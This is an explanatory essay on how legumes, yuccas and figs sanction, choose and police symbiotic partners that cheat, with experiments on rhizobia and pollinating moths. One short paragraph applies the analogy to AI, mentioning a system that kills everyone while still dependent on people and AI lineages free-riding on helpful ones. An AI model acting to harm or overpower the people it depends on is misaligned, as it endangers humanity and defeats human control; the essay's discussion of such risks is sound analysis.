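# How hosts punish, choose and police their partners in biological cooperation, and what this implies for human leverage over AI

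## Why would a partner that depends on its host cheat it?

In biology, a mutualism is an interaction between two species from which both gain on balance. Bees feed on nectar and carry pollen between flowers. Fungi around plant roots supply the plants with phosphate and take carbohydrates in return. In many mutualisms, one partner is much larger and gives the other food or housing. Biologists call the larger partner the host and the smaller one, which lives in or on the host or breeds in it, the symbiont. The symbiont's service is what it does for the host.

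A standard example is the partnership between legumes (peas, beans, clover, soybeans) and rhizobia, soil bacteria that enter the plant's roots. The root grows a small swelling, called a nodule, around the bacteria. There they fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen gas into ammonia that the plant can use. In return, the plant gives them carbon from photosynthesis. The bacteria benefit greatly from this arrangement. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* cites an estimate that more than 99% of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules. When old nodules decay and release their bacteria, the soil population can rise as much as 200-fold.

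Many of the bacteria don't keep the plant well supplied, even though they depend heavily on it. In *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*, Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues (2023) tested eight strains from the wild nodules of one small legume. The strains ranged from highly beneficial to useless to the plant.

### What counts as cheating

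Fitness is the number of surviving offspring or descendants an organism leaves, relative to its competitors. A strain of rhizobia competes with other strains of rhizobia, not with the plant, so it spreads if it leaves more descendants than they do. The plant's health affects which strains spread only so far as it benefits some strains more than others.

Cheating means gaining fitness at a partner's expense by giving it less service than others do. A strain that fixes little nitrogen because of a defect, and grows no faster for it, is a poor partner but not a cheater. Cheating doesn't require intention, so a bacterium cheats if it has inherited a way of growing that fits this definition. Chomicki, Werner and colleagues (*Compartmentalization drives the evolution of symbiotic cooperation*) count only organisms descended from mutualists as cheaters, which excludes parasites that never gave any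 service.

The definition assumes that a partner loses something by serving its host, which is not always true. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* objects that several prominent models count everything a partner hands over as a loss, which guarantees that cheating is possible in them. In its simulations of plants trading with root fungi, cheating was impossible in many situations because no change of strategy could help one side while hurting the other. An incentive to cheat therefore has to be shown case by case. The assumption looks reasonable for rhizobia, since the carbon a bacterium burns to fix nitrogen can't go into growth.

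### One host, many symbionts

In *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues ask why symbionts provide a costly service to a host when this also helps their competitors on the same host. A legume can carry tens to thousands of nodules, each usually founded by a single bacterium. Neighbouring nodules may hold different strains, and all of them draw on the same plant.

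Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. A plant has ten nodules, five founded by strain A and five by strain B. It feeds all ten equally, and the more nitrogen it receives, the more sugar it can give them. If all ten nodules fix nitrogen, each gets enough sugar to produce 16 units of offspring. If only five do, each of the ten gets enough for 13. If none do, each still gets enough for 10, because the plant finds some nitrogen in the soil. A nodule that fixes nitrogen uses up sugar that could have produced 4 units of offspring.

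| | Offspring per nodule, strain A | Offspring per nodule, strain B |
|---|---|---|
| Both strains fix nitrogen | 12 | 12 |
| A fixes, B does not | 9 | 13 |
| Neither fixes | 10 | 10 |

B leaves more offspring by not fixing nitrogen, whatever A does. If A fixes it, B leaves 13 offspring instead of 12, and if A doesn't, B leaves 10 instead of 9. The same is true of A, so neither strain fixes nitrogen. Each leaves 10 offspring, though each would have left 12 if both had fixed it, and the plant goes short of nitrogen.

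In this example, strain B depends entirely on the plant for sugar, but it still gains by cheating because it bears only part of the damage. If B stops fixing nitrogen, it saves 4 units of sugar, and every nodule, including its own, receives 3 fewer. B therefore gains 1 unit overall, while strain A and the plant bear the rest of the loss.

The effect compounds each season. Suppose every plant in a field starts with an equal mix of the two strains, each plant's sugar rises in step with the share of its nodules that fix nitrogen, and next year's seedlings pick up the strains in the proportions this year's nodules released. The fixing strain then falls from 50% of the bacteria to 41% after one season, 32% after two and 24% after three.

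Most real mutualisms do not collapse this way. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* describes the same prediction of collapse, then notes that cheats and good partners can coexist over long spans of evolutionary time. The example is missing something, and much of the research on mutualism tries to identify it.

### Relatedness, and where the symbionts come from

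One missing piece is how the strains are distributed among hosts. If strain B held nine of the ten nodules instead of five, then by ceasing to fix it would lose 5.4 units of sugar per nodule to save 4, and fixing would pay. With these numbers the break-even point is a two-thirds share of the plant. (This assumes that the offspring go on to compete across the whole field. If they competed only with bacteria from the same plant, the idle strain's lead of 4 units over its neighbour would decide the matter whatever its share.)

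Relatedness is the degree to which two individuals share genes beyond the population average. In the cases that matter here, it runs from 0 for two individuals drawn at random to 1 for members of a clone. The more closely related the symbionts in a host are, the more of the benefit from each one's service to the host goes to copies of its own genes.

Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, gives an example in which cheats outbreed cooperators inside every group, and cooperation survives only if the groups differ enough in their share of cooperators. Each cooperator leaves one offspring and helps every other member of its group to produce one more. Each cheat leaves two and helps nobody. Suppose one group of six has a single cooperator and another has five. The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 17% to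 6% in the first and from 83% to 78% in the second. But the second group grows to 32 members and the first only to 16, so cooperators rise from 50% to 54% of the two groups combined. If the same twelve individuals instead form two groups of three cooperators and three cheats, cooperators fall to 37.5%.

How a host gets its symbionts largely determines which of these situations it is in. Some hosts inherit them from a parent, which usually keeps the variety of symbionts inside one host low. It also means that a symbiont's descendants will live in the host's descendants, so a symbiont that harms its host's reproduction also harms its own. These partnerships can become very close. Chomicki and colleagues describe flatworms of the genus *Paracatenula*, which have lost their mouths and digestive tracts over some 500 million years of living on what their inherited bacteria supply. The bacteria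 make up as much as half of the worm's body. Inheritance doesn't remove the conflict, though. Mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria and pass from parent to offspring. Shou points out that mitochondria that replicate in ways that harm the cell still displace the others within it. They fail in the longer run because the hosts that carry many of them do badly.

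Other hosts pick up their symbionts anew each generation. A legume seedling takes its rhizobia from the soil, and yuccas and figs depend on insects that fly in from elsewhere. Cooperation is harder to sustain in these cases, because the symbionts on one host may be a mixture of unrelated strains whose descendants will leave for other hosts, so they lose little if their current host sets few seeds. Chomicki and colleagues report that genetic uniformity among the symbionts stabilises cooperation, and that the route of transmission matters because it affects uniformity. A host that draws its symbionts from a mixed population could in principle do as well as one that inherits them, if it could sort the ones it takes in.

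The two textbook explanations of cooperation within a species are of limited help in explaining cooperation between species. Kin selection favors helping relatives, and a bean plant and a bacterium are not relatives. In tit-for-tat reciprocity, each side repeats the other's last move. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, following an argument by the theorist Frank, notes that this requires remembering past encounters and recognizing individuals, and that it breaks down when partners mix.

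### Four answers

The first division of the possible explanations comes from Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*. The literature of the time relied on one type of model, typified by the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players meet repeatedly and can retaliate for past defections. Bull and Rice called this mechanism partner fidelity. The same individuals stay together for an indefinite series of exchanges, and one that fails to cooperate is penalised in later rounds. They argued that a few cases fit a different mechanism, partner choice, in which partners meet only once but an asymmetry between them lets one side favour cooperative partners before exploitation can occur. Their possible examples were the yucca with its moth and the fig with its wasp.

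Biologists have since refined the scheme, and four terms now cover most of the ground:

- Partner fidelity feedback is the automatic return of benefit or harm to a partner because its own success depends on the host's success. The host need not detect anything. A symbiont that weakens its host simply has a weaker host to live on.
- Partner choice is selecting, keeping or leaving partners according to their quality or past behaviour. A reef fish that swims off to another cleaner after a bite is exercising it.
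- A sanction is a host response, after the partnership has begun, that lowers the fitness of a partner giving poor service. A legume that cuts the oxygen supply to a nodule fixing no nitrogen imposes one.
- Policing is action by members of a group that stops other members from reproducing or taking selfishly. Honeybee workers do it when they eat eggs that other workers have laid.

The borders between these mechanisms are not settled. Montoya and colleagues list the fig tree's dropping of overexploited fruit as a sanction, but Bull and Rice had put the fig under partner choice. Shou describes a well-known framework that treats sanctions as one form of partner choice. Shou also describes other authors who hold that a yucca shedding damaged flowers is only fidelity feedback, so it is disputed whether some "sanctions" are punishment at all. The mechanisms can also work together. When Montoya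 and colleagues gave their legume two strains at a time, in all 28 possible pairs, the better strain of a pair tended to found more of the nodules (partner choice), and better strains also multiplied more inside the nodules they occupied (sanctions).

### Modules

To sanction a symbiont, a host must treat it differently from its neighbours, but a plant has no brain to track how each one performs. Many species solve this problem with modules, which are parts of the host, such as nodules or fruits, that it can feed or abandon separately. If each module holds one symbiont or one family of symbionts, the module's output reflects the quality of its occupant. The host can then sanction the right partner through a purely local response, sending more sugar to productive modules and less to the others. Chomicki and colleagues argue that without such divisions, a host can respond only to its partners'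 collective performance, and selfish strains can spread by exploiting the others' work.

Suppose the invented plant has five nodules of strain A, which fixes nitrogen, and five of strain B, which doesn't. The plant hands out the same total amount of sugar as before, but gives each working nodule 18 units and each idle one 8, instead of giving all ten 13. Strain A spends 4 units per nodule on fixing and leaves 14 offspring per nodule, while strain B leaves 8. A much smaller difference in feeding would still put strain A ahead, as long as it was larger than the 4 units that fixing uses.

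Plants also do this with larger guests. Nautilus' *Plants and Their Ants*, an interview with Chomicki, describes *Squamellaria*, a plant genus that shelters ants in return for food. These plants keep their ants in separate compartments, and Chomicki has found that this can prevent the cooperation from breaking down.

The separation is often incomplete. A nodule sometimes contains two strains, and whatever the plant does to the nodule affects both. Root fungi are even harder to isolate. The plant encloses only the small branching structures through which the fungus delivers nutrients inside root cells. There is evidence that the less productive of these structures degenerate sooner, but the rest of the fungus grows unenclosed through the soil and can shift its resources elsewhere. Researchers also still largely don't know how a legume gauges the output of a single nodule.

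Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. AI Impacts, a research group, has argued that a system that killed everyone while it still had those needs would probably doom itself. It is less clear whether the same needs would also make a system serve people well, because the shared-host problem arises here too. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that a line of AI systems that helps people takes on the burden of doing so, while competing lines may share the benefit.

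## How do legumes punish root bacteria that fix no nitrogen?

A legume has to build a nodule and begin feeding it before the bacteria inside can fix nitrogen. The plant therefore cannot punish them for fixing none until they have had time to fix some.

### From the soil to the nodule and back

A legume root releases compounds called flavonoids. Compatible rhizobia respond by making signal molecules called Nod factors, which cause the root hairs to curl and trap the bacteria. The root starts to grow a nodule, and the bacteria multiply inward along narrow tubes until plant cells inside the nodule take them up. The bacteria turn into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen, only inside those cells. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, point out that infection and fixation happen at different times and in different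 places. A strain that has lost the ability to fix nitrogen may therefore enter roots as easily as any other.

Once the nodule is working, the plant sends sugar down from its leaves, converts it into small organic acids such as malate, and passes these to the bacteroids. The bacteroids burn the acids with oxygen and use the energy to run nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. The plant builds the resulting ammonia into amino acids and other compounds. Annet Westhoek, who co-led much of the pea research described below, explained in the University of Oxford's *Pea plants make smart investment decisions* (2021) that the bacteria supply nitrogen only after a few days in the nodule. Until then, the plant has no way to tell a good strain from a bad one.

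Once the plant has the nitrogen it needs, or dies, the nodule breaks down and its bacteria escape into the soil. Even a small share of the nodules can raise a strain's numbers in the soil for years. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* cites a strain that held only 7% of the nodules on some soybeans. It was ten times as abundant in soil where the nodules had decayed as in soil where the plants had been removed first, and a fivefold difference persisted for five years.

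The plant controls the bacteria's oxygen as well as their food. Oxygen destroys nitrogenase, but the bacteroids need oxygen to respire. Legumes therefore keep free oxygen inside the nodule very low and use leghaemoglobin, a protein related to the haemoglobin in blood, to carry oxygen to the bacteroids. A layer of nodule tissue limits how fast oxygen diffuses in, and the plant can make this layer more or less permeable. Making it less permeable slows respiration for everything inside the nodule, and probably slows growth too.

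Whether this punishment affects the next generation of bacteria depends partly on the plant species. In soybeans, bacteroids (the form of the bacteria that can fix nitrogen) can start dividing again after the nodule breaks down. In peas and alfalfa, they swell and permanently lose that ability. The only bacteria that survive to leave a pea nodule are those that never became bacteroids and so never fixed nitrogen. Starving pea bacteroids therefore has no evolutionary effect unless it also harms these undifferentiated bacteria, which usually belong to the same clone as the bacteroids.

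### Soybeans in argon

Natural strains that fix little nitrogen also differ from good strains in other ways, so a nodule around a poor strain might be small for reasons unrelated to nitrogen. Kiers and colleagues avoided this problem in 2003 by using one good strain and changing the air. They replaced the nitrogen, which makes up about 80% of ordinary air, with argon, an inert gas. Only about 0.03% nitrogen remained, which they estimated cut fixation to about 1% of normal. The treated and untreated nodules held the same strain, so any difference between them had to come from the missing nitrogen.

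They did this at three scales:

- Whole plants: in 11 pairs of soybeans, one plant of each pair had all its roots in argon and oxygen and the other had them in air. The counts came three months after planting.
- Half root systems: each of 12 plants had its roots divided between two chambers, one with argon and one with air, for five weeks.
- Single nodules: two nodules of equal size on the same plant each sat in a small chamber of their own, one with argon and one with air, for ten days. The group ran this experiment six times.

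At every scale, the bacteria that could fix nitrogen grew to larger numbers. Stopping fixation cut reproduction by about 50%. Twice as many fixing bacteria also reached the surrounding sand or water, and bacteria from fixing nodules survived better over five months in sterile sand.

Of the three results, the whole-plant one is the weakest evidence of sanctions. A plant with no working nodules is short of nitrogen and grows badly, so its bacteria might do badly only because their host does. The split-root experiment largely removes this problem, since both halves of the roots belonged to the same plant. The single-nodule experiment removes it almost entirely, because one nodule that fixes no nitrogen hardly changes the plant's supply. The bacteria in that nodule still did worse than those in the nodule next to it.

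Kiers and colleagues thought it unlikely that the bacteria in argon had instead run short of nitrogen for their own growth. In air, the bacteroids fix enough nitrogen to double their numbers in less than an hour, so even 1% of that rate would have let them quadruple during the ten days.

In the single nodules, both the oxygen level inside the nodule and the nodule's permeability to oxygen had dropped within 48 hours of the switch to argon. A shortage of sugar should have raised the oxygen level, because bacteria with too little to burn use less oxygen. When briefly given plenty of oxygen, the idle nodules also respired about as fast as the others, which suggests that they still had fuel. Consistent with this, *Photoassimilate partitioning in nodulated soybean III* (Walsh, Thorpe and Minchin, 1998) found no change in the share of carbon going to the nodules when soybean roots were kept in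 argon for over three hours. But three hours is a short time, and Kiers and colleagues called reduced oxygen only a possible mechanism. They did not test whether giving the oxygen back would restore the bacteria's growth.

Another limitation of the argon method is that nitrogenase keeps using energy in argon, but releases hydrogen gas instead of making ammonia. The bacteria therefore still used much of the energy that a real cheat would save by not fixing nitrogen. In the invented ten-nodule plant described earlier, a fixing nodule received 13 units of sugar, used 4 for fixation and left 9 offspring. If a sanction halved the 9 to 4.5 for bacteria that still used their 4 units, a cheat that saved those units would leave 8.5, only slightly fewer than the fixing nodule's 9.

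Tests with true non-fixing mutants are therefore important, and in soybeans their results have been different. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* reports soybeans that received a normal strain together with a mutant that formed nodules equally well but lacked working nitrogenase. The number of living bacteria in the nodules gave no evidence of sanctions. Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, cite a similar result from soybean nodules up to five weeks old and suggest that the bacteria may be harmed later. The pea experiments support this suggestion.

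### Punishing bacteria that never fixed nitrogen

Soybeans were a convenient choice because their bacteroids can reproduce. Oono, Anderson and Denison (2011) tested whether sanctions also work in peas and alfalfa, whose bacteroids can't. They divided each plant's roots, kept one half in a nitrogen-free mix of argon and oxygen and the other in air, and counted the bacteria per nodule that could still reproduce. In both species, nodules on the argon side had fewer. So when bacteroids deliver no nitrogen, their undifferentiated clonemates in the same nodule also leave fewer descendants.

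The undifferentiated bacteria fix no nitrogen, but they carry the same genes as the bacteroids in their nodule. Punishing the whole nodule therefore selects against a strain whose bacteroids fix no nitrogen, even though the bacteroids themselves would not have reproduced anyway.

The evidence on alfalfa may not be settled. Underwood and Poole cite a 2025 report by Brar and colleagues that non-fixing bacteria can escape sanctions in alfalfa nodules and grow there as parasites.

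### Peas cannot keep the bad strain out

A plant would waste less if it never let in a strain that fixes no nitrogen. Westhoek and colleagues tested whether peas can keep such strains out. They compared a strain that fixes nitrogen well with an otherwise identical strain in which they had disabled one gene that nitrogenase requires. They added markers that stained the nodules blue or magenta according to the strain inside, and gave pea seedlings the two strains in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1.

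The fixing strain's share of the nodules almost exactly matched its share of the mixture, so the roots showed no sign of favouring it as nodules formed. Plotting one percentage against the other gave a slope of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.02), where 1.0 means no discrimination. After the nodules had formed, however, those with the fixing strain covered 1.20 square millimetres on average, more than twice the area of those with the mutant.

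Earlier studies had reported that legumes select good strains as the bacteria enter the root. Westhoek and colleagues answer that nearly all of those studies compared strains that differed in much more than fixation. Some bacteria swim faster, attach to roots better or make antibiotics against their rivals, and any of these traits could help them form more nodules. Such differences could also explain the partner choice that Montoya and colleagues found among wild strains.

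They also argue that screening at the door could not protect a legume for long. A mutation in any of many genes can stop a strain from fixing nitrogen, and the plant would need a separate way to detect each one. Bacteria go through many generations in the time a plant takes for one, so new defects would keep arriving faster than plants could evolve the means to detect them. A response to the nitrogen itself doesn't have this weakness, since it works whatever the reason for the shortfall. (Legumes do exclude many bacteria by their signals. They just can't exclude an otherwise compatible strain for failing to fix.)

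### Punishment depends on the alternatives

Strains that fix no nitrogen are useful in the laboratory, but they seem to be rare in the field, while strains that fix a moderate amount are common there, according to *Host regulation of the legume-rhizobia symbiosis* (2021), an Oxford thesis. How a plant treats a mediocre strain therefore matters a good deal.

A plant might punish only nodules whose nitrogen output falls below some fixed level, scale its punishment to output, or compare each nodule with the rest. Several studies favour scaling. *Measured sanctions* (Kiers, Rousseau and Denison, 2006) concluded that soybeans detect differences in how much nitrogen nodules fix and punish accordingly. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that soybeans imposed partial sanctions when fixation was intermediate. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta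 fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* compared related strains on a small wild legume and found more bacteria per nodule on the plants that had grown larger. However, this relationship accounted for only about a fifth of the variation among plants in a growth chamber and was not statistically significant in a greenhouse.

Pea plants punish a strain partly based on how it compares with the other strains in their nodules, which biologists call conditional sanctioning. Westhoek, Clark and colleagues showed this in 2021 with three strains that differed only in how much nitrogen they fixed: a good one, one that fixed about 30% as much, and one that fixed none. They gave the plants two strains at a time. The plants treated the intermediate strain normally when it was paired with the non-fixing strain. When it was paired with the good strain, its nodules stayed small and white, and their carbon supply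 had dropped before any difference in size was visible. The intermediate strain had the same genes in both cases, and only the strain in the plant's other nodules differed.

Underwood and Poole extended this work in three experiments, measuring punishment by nodule size after 28 days. This measure is indirect, but it had agreed with direct measurements of carbon supply.

One experiment tested where the comparison happens by dividing each pea's roots between two pots, with the good strain in one and the intermediate strain in the other. The intermediate nodules were still much smaller, by about as much as when both strains grew in both pots. A nodule's neighbours therefore don't matter, and a poor strain gains no protection by clustering with nodules of the same strain. Some signal about the state of the whole plant must reach each nodule.

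Another experiment tested how finely peas discriminate by adding a strain that fixed about 67% as much nitrogen as the good one. The intermediate strain fixed about 43% as much in these tests, compared with 30% in the earlier work. The 67% strain had smaller nodules when it shared a plant with the good strain than when it had the plant to itself. When it shared a plant with the 43% strain, its nodules were no smaller, and the 43% strain had small nodules instead. Peas can therefore respond to a difference of a third or less, although nobody has yet found the smallest difference that triggers a response.

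The remaining experiment varied the ratio of good to intermediate strain from 9:1 to 1:9. The intermediate strain's nodules grew bigger as its share of the nodules rose. When it held nearly all of them, its nodules were almost as big as the good strain's. The good strain's nodules stayed about the same size throughout. Underwood and Poole suggest that a plant with few good nodules can't get enough nitrogen from those alone, so it has to keep feeding the others. An intermediate strain that gets into most of the nodules therefore escapes most of the punishment.

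In the simplest explanation of how a pea makes the comparison, each nodule's nitrogen output produces a local signal, and the plant combines this with a signal of its overall nitrogen status. Molecules that may be involved include proteins that detect nitrate, the hormone abscisic acid, and SnRK1, an enzyme that raises the supply of malate to bacteroids.

Underwood and Poole also consider an explanation that needs no comparison. Fixation uses a lot of energy, so a nodule that fixes more nitrogen might simply draw in more carbon. But then a strain that used its carbon to multiply would receive just as much as one that used it for fixation. The argon experiments are also evidence against this explanation, because nitrogenase goes on using energy in argon, yet the nodules still fared worse.

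### What falls, and when

Smaller nodules don't prove that the bacteria inside will leave fewer descendants. In the 2021 experiments, the punished pea nodules were already small at 28 days but held about as many living bacteria as unpunished ones. By 56 days, the number in the punished nodules had collapsed.

In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) set out to explain the gap. They crushed nodules at 28 days and used a flow cytometer, which counts and sizes cells one at a time, to tell the large bacteroids from the small undifferentiated bacteria. They compared intermediate-strain nodules on plants that also had the good strain with intermediate-strain nodules on plants that also had the non-fixing strain. The punished nodules, those on plants with the good strain, had fewer bacteroids and smaller undifferentiated bacteria,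 but the number of undifferentiated bacteria was not lower. Bacteria shrink when they starve, so the smaller size probably reflects the reduced carbon supply.

Putting these results together with the two earlier pea studies gives a sequence:

| Days after inoculation | Punished pea nodules, compared with unpunished ones |
|---|---|
| 16 | Smaller and rounder |
| 28 | Less carbon, fewer bacteroids and smaller undifferentiated bacteria, but no drop in the number of undifferentiated bacteria |
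| 35 | Plant cells misshapen, with the infected region drawing back from the nodule's edge |
| 56 | Far fewer living bacteria |

In peas only the undifferentiated bacteria reproduce, so at 28 days the punishment had not yet reduced the number that could found new nodules. The non-fixing strain even had more undifferentiated bacteria per nodule than the good strain. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the bacteria may feed on dying bacteroids, or that fixation may somehow hold back bacterial division, which would leave a non-fixing strain free to divide. Either way, an experiment that stopped at four weeks and counted only living bacteria would have found no sanctions in peas, or even an apparent advantage for not fixing nitrogen. This could explain some of the negative results from soybeans, but the two species differ in so many ways that the explanation needs its own test.

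The sanction works only if nodules last long enough for the starved bacteria to die. If a plant dies or a farmer pulls it up at four weeks, a non-fixing strain may release more bacteria into the soil than a fixing strain does.

### Inside a punished nodule

Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, looked for the mechanism behind these changes in a small relative of alfalfa. They stopped fixation either by using a mutant strain that lacked part of nitrogenase or by giving a normal strain argon in place of nitrogen gas. In a third treatment, they gave the plants a large amount of nitrogen fertiliser, which also makes legumes shut down their nodules. They then measured thousands of proteins and small molecules in the nodules.

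The nodules had lower levels of 176 plant proteins that are normally found only in nodules or are more plentiful there. These included nodule cysteine-rich peptides, which are short proteins that help turn bacteria into bacteroids, and leghaemoglobin. The fall in leghaemoglobin turned the nodules from pink to pale and probably meant less oxygen for the bacteria.

The carbon supply also changed. Levels of sugars such as sucrose fell, and levels of succinic acid, one of the acids bacteroids feed on, generally fell too. Nodules with the mutant strain filled with starch. In a healthy nodule, starch builds up in young tissue and then disappears where fixation begins, presumably because the plant breaks it down to feed the bacteroids. In the mutant's nodules, much of the starch remained stored in the plant's cells.

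The plants also activated immune defences, which a plant has to hold back to let rhizobia live inside it. Levels rose for 117 proteins that are normally scarce in nodules, including enzymes that attack microbes and others that strengthen cell walls. The plants added a phosphate group to an immune regulator called RIN4, at a site where the same change makes another plant species resistant to disease.

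Even so, staining for dead bacteria showed that most of those in the mutant's nodules were still alive after three weeks. They made less nitrogen-fixing machinery and more of the proteins for taking up sugar, swimming and dividing, much as free-living bacteria do. Chen and colleagues conclude that the plant mainly restricts growth, and that the bacteria may survive its defences by turning on their own stress responses. This agrees with the pea results, in which the bacteria starved weeks before their numbers fell much.

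These measurements show which changes occur together, but not which of them harms the bacteria. Oxygen, carbon, peptides and defences all shifted at about the same time, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody has established how much oxygen and carbon each contribute. All the nodules on a plant also had the same treatment, so the study doesn't show a plant singling out one nodule. The fertilised plants also lost symbiotic proteins and raised their defences, even though their bacteria could fix nitrogen. At least part of the response is therefore a general way of closing down nodules that don't benefit the plant.

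### Two strains in one nodule

A non-fixing strain might avoid punishment by sharing a nodule with a strain that fixes nitrogen. How often strains share nodules is uncertain. Westhoek and colleagues found two strains in only about 2% of their pea nodules, though the percentage rose when they added more bacteria to the soil. Underwood and colleagues cite frequencies above 20%, and *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia* describes mixed nodules as common in wild lupines.

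In a mixed nodule, which contains more than one strain, each plant cell holds only one strain and each strain occupies its own sector. The plant could therefore, in principle, shut down only the cells that hold a non-fixing strain. Underwood and colleagues tested this in pea nodules that contained both a nitrogen-fixing strain and a non-fixing one. The two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids and bacteria of similar size. Microscopy also showed that the plant cells around both strains broke down at the same time, so peas seem to treat a mixed nodule as a unit.

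The plants did punish mixed nodules, however. These nodules had fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the fixing strain and more than nodules with only the non-fixing one, as expected if the plant responds to a nodule's total output. Underwood and colleagues conclude that sharing a nodule is not an especially good way for a non-fixing strain to escape punishment, because the plant punishes the nodule if that strain takes up much of it.

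This conclusion somewhat understates the harm to the nitrogen-fixing strain, which receives the same punishment when it shares a nodule with a non-fixing strain. Within the mixed nodules, the non-fixing strain also had significantly more undifferentiated bacteria than the fixing strain at 28 days. As in a plant not divided into modules, cheating in a mixed nodule harms all the bacteria inside. The outcome depends on how many bacteria of each strain survive until the nodule decays, but the counts from mixed nodules stop at 28 days.

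Other legumes seem to do better than peas at this. In the studies that Underwood and colleagues review, the methods differ along with the species:

| Plant | Can its bacteroids reproduce? | Does the plant treat the two strains in a mixed nodule differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Pea | No | No difference in bacteroid numbers, bacterial size or timing of cell breakdown |
| Soybean | Yes | No significant difference in the chemistry of the two sectors |
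| *Mimosa pudica* | Yes | Yes: cells with the poor strain age sooner |
| *Lotus japonicus* and *Acmispon strigosus* | Yes | Yes: cells with the poor strain age sooner |

One proposed explanation is that shutting down single cells would be pointless in peas, because it would affect only bacteroids, which cannot reproduce, and miss the undifferentiated bacteria, which can. Where bacteroids can reproduce, shutting down their cells would directly reduce a cheat's descendants. This explanation fits peas, *Mimosa*, *Lotus* and *Acmispon*, but not soybeans, whose bacteroids can reproduce and which still showed no difference between the sectors. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods, since the soybean study examined chemistry, while the studies that found a difference examined when cells aged.

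## How do yuccas and figs punish pollinators that overexploit them?

Yuccas and fig trees punish pollinators by dropping a flower or young fruit, which kills every immature insect inside it. This sanction is blunter than that of legumes, which may starve a nodule for weeks and still leave many of the bacteria inside it alive.

Those insects are the offspring of the plant's own pollinators. Many plants reward pollinators with nectar, but yuccas and figs reward them with some of their seeds. A female moth or wasp brings pollen to the flowers and lays eggs in them, and her larvae feed on tissue that could have produced seeds. The plants and their pollinators depend on each other. Yucca moths, for example, are the only pollinators of yuccas, and their larvae eat only yucca seeds.

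Each extra egg may give the insect another descendant, but it leaves the plant with fewer seeds. Pollinating also takes time, which an insect could save if another female had already brought pollen to the same flower. An insect can therefore exploit the plant by laying too many eggs or delivering too little pollen.

The plant can punish the insects because their larvae can't crawl to another fruit if their own falls, so each fruit works as a module, like a legume's nodule. The mother never learns what happened. *Phytophagous insect oviposition shifts in response to probability of flower abortion* (Jadeja and Tenhumberg, 2017) reports that a female yucca moth lives three to five days as an adult and that her eggs take seven to ten days to hatch. A fig wasp dies inside the fig where she lays. Dropping a fruit can therefore change the insects' behaviour only by changing which of them leave descendants.

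### Which flowers a yucca keeps

A female yucca moth collects a ball of pollen, drills into the base of a flower and places an egg beside the ovules, which become seeds once fertilised. She then pushes pollen into the opening at the flower's tip. She may lay several eggs in one flower without pollinating after every one. The surviving larvae chew their way out 30 to 40 days later and burrow into the soil.

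Yuccas produce far more flowers than they can ripen into fruit. According to Jadeja and Tenhumberg, they keep fewer than 15% on average, and 95% of the flowers they drop fall within a week of opening. Since the plant has to lose most of its flowers anyway, it gives up little by being selective about which ones it drops.

Pellmyr and Huth showed in 1994 that yuccas were less likely to keep a flower the more moth eggs it contained, and more likely to keep it the more times moths had pollinated it. A moth that lays many eggs in one flower therefore risks losing all of them, while one that pollinates thoroughly improves her larvae's chances. Marr, Brock and Pellmyr (2001), in *Coexistence of mutualists and antagonists*, credit this selective dropping of flowers with limiting the pollinators' larvae to about 26% of the seeds in a fruit.

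Yuccas seem to respond to damage rather than to eggs. When the common yucca moth *Tegeticula yuccasella* drills into a flower, she wounds ovules, which quickly die and leave a visible constriction in the fruit. Yuccas tend to drop the flowers with many damaged ovules. They therefore don't need to recognise an egg, much as a legume doesn't need to recognise a bacterial gene that has stopped working.

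However, damage is only a rough guide to the number of eggs. *Understanding stability in mutualisms* (Segraves 2003) found that *T. yuccasella* moths laid an egg in only about 45% of their attempts. If failed attempts also wound ovules, a flower could be heavily damaged but contain few larvae. *Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms* (Shapiro and Addicott 2004) found that, in another yucca species, the number of damaged ovules varied considerably among flowers with the same number of egg-laying attempts.

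### How much of the dropping is selective?

Most moth eggs would die even if yuccas dropped their flowers at random. To show that the plant sanctions heavy egg-laying, researchers need to find that flowers with more eggs fall more often.

Some yuccas don't show this pattern. Addicott and Bao examined three pairings of moth and yucca in 1999 and found selective dropping in only one of them.

Shapiro and Addicott measured the effect of selective flower dropping in *Yucca kanabensis* and one of its moths, *Tegeticula altiplanella*. Flower dropping killed 95.5% of the moth's eggs. The plants dropped so many of the flowers visited by moths that dropping the same number at random would have killed 93.9%. By this measure, selectivity added only 1.6 percentage points.

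The effect looks larger when measured by surviving eggs. Random flower dropping would have spared 61 of every 1,000 eggs, but the actual dropping spared 45, about a quarter fewer. The flowers the plants kept must therefore have held about a quarter fewer eggs than the average visited flower. Natural selection acts on differences in the number of survivors, so a difference of this size could matter to a moth even though nearly all eggs die either way.

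The case that selective dropping keeps the number of moths down is weaker. To do that, it would have to kill a larger share of the eggs on flower stalks where moths laid more eggs per flower overall. Shapiro and Addicott found no such increase, and calculated that there would have been none even if the plants had always kept the flowers with the fewest eggs. A yucca can only choose among the flowers it has, so if moths lay many eggs in all of them, even the flowers with the fewest eggs contain many. Peas have a similar problem when an intermediate strain of bacteria occupies nearly all their nodules.

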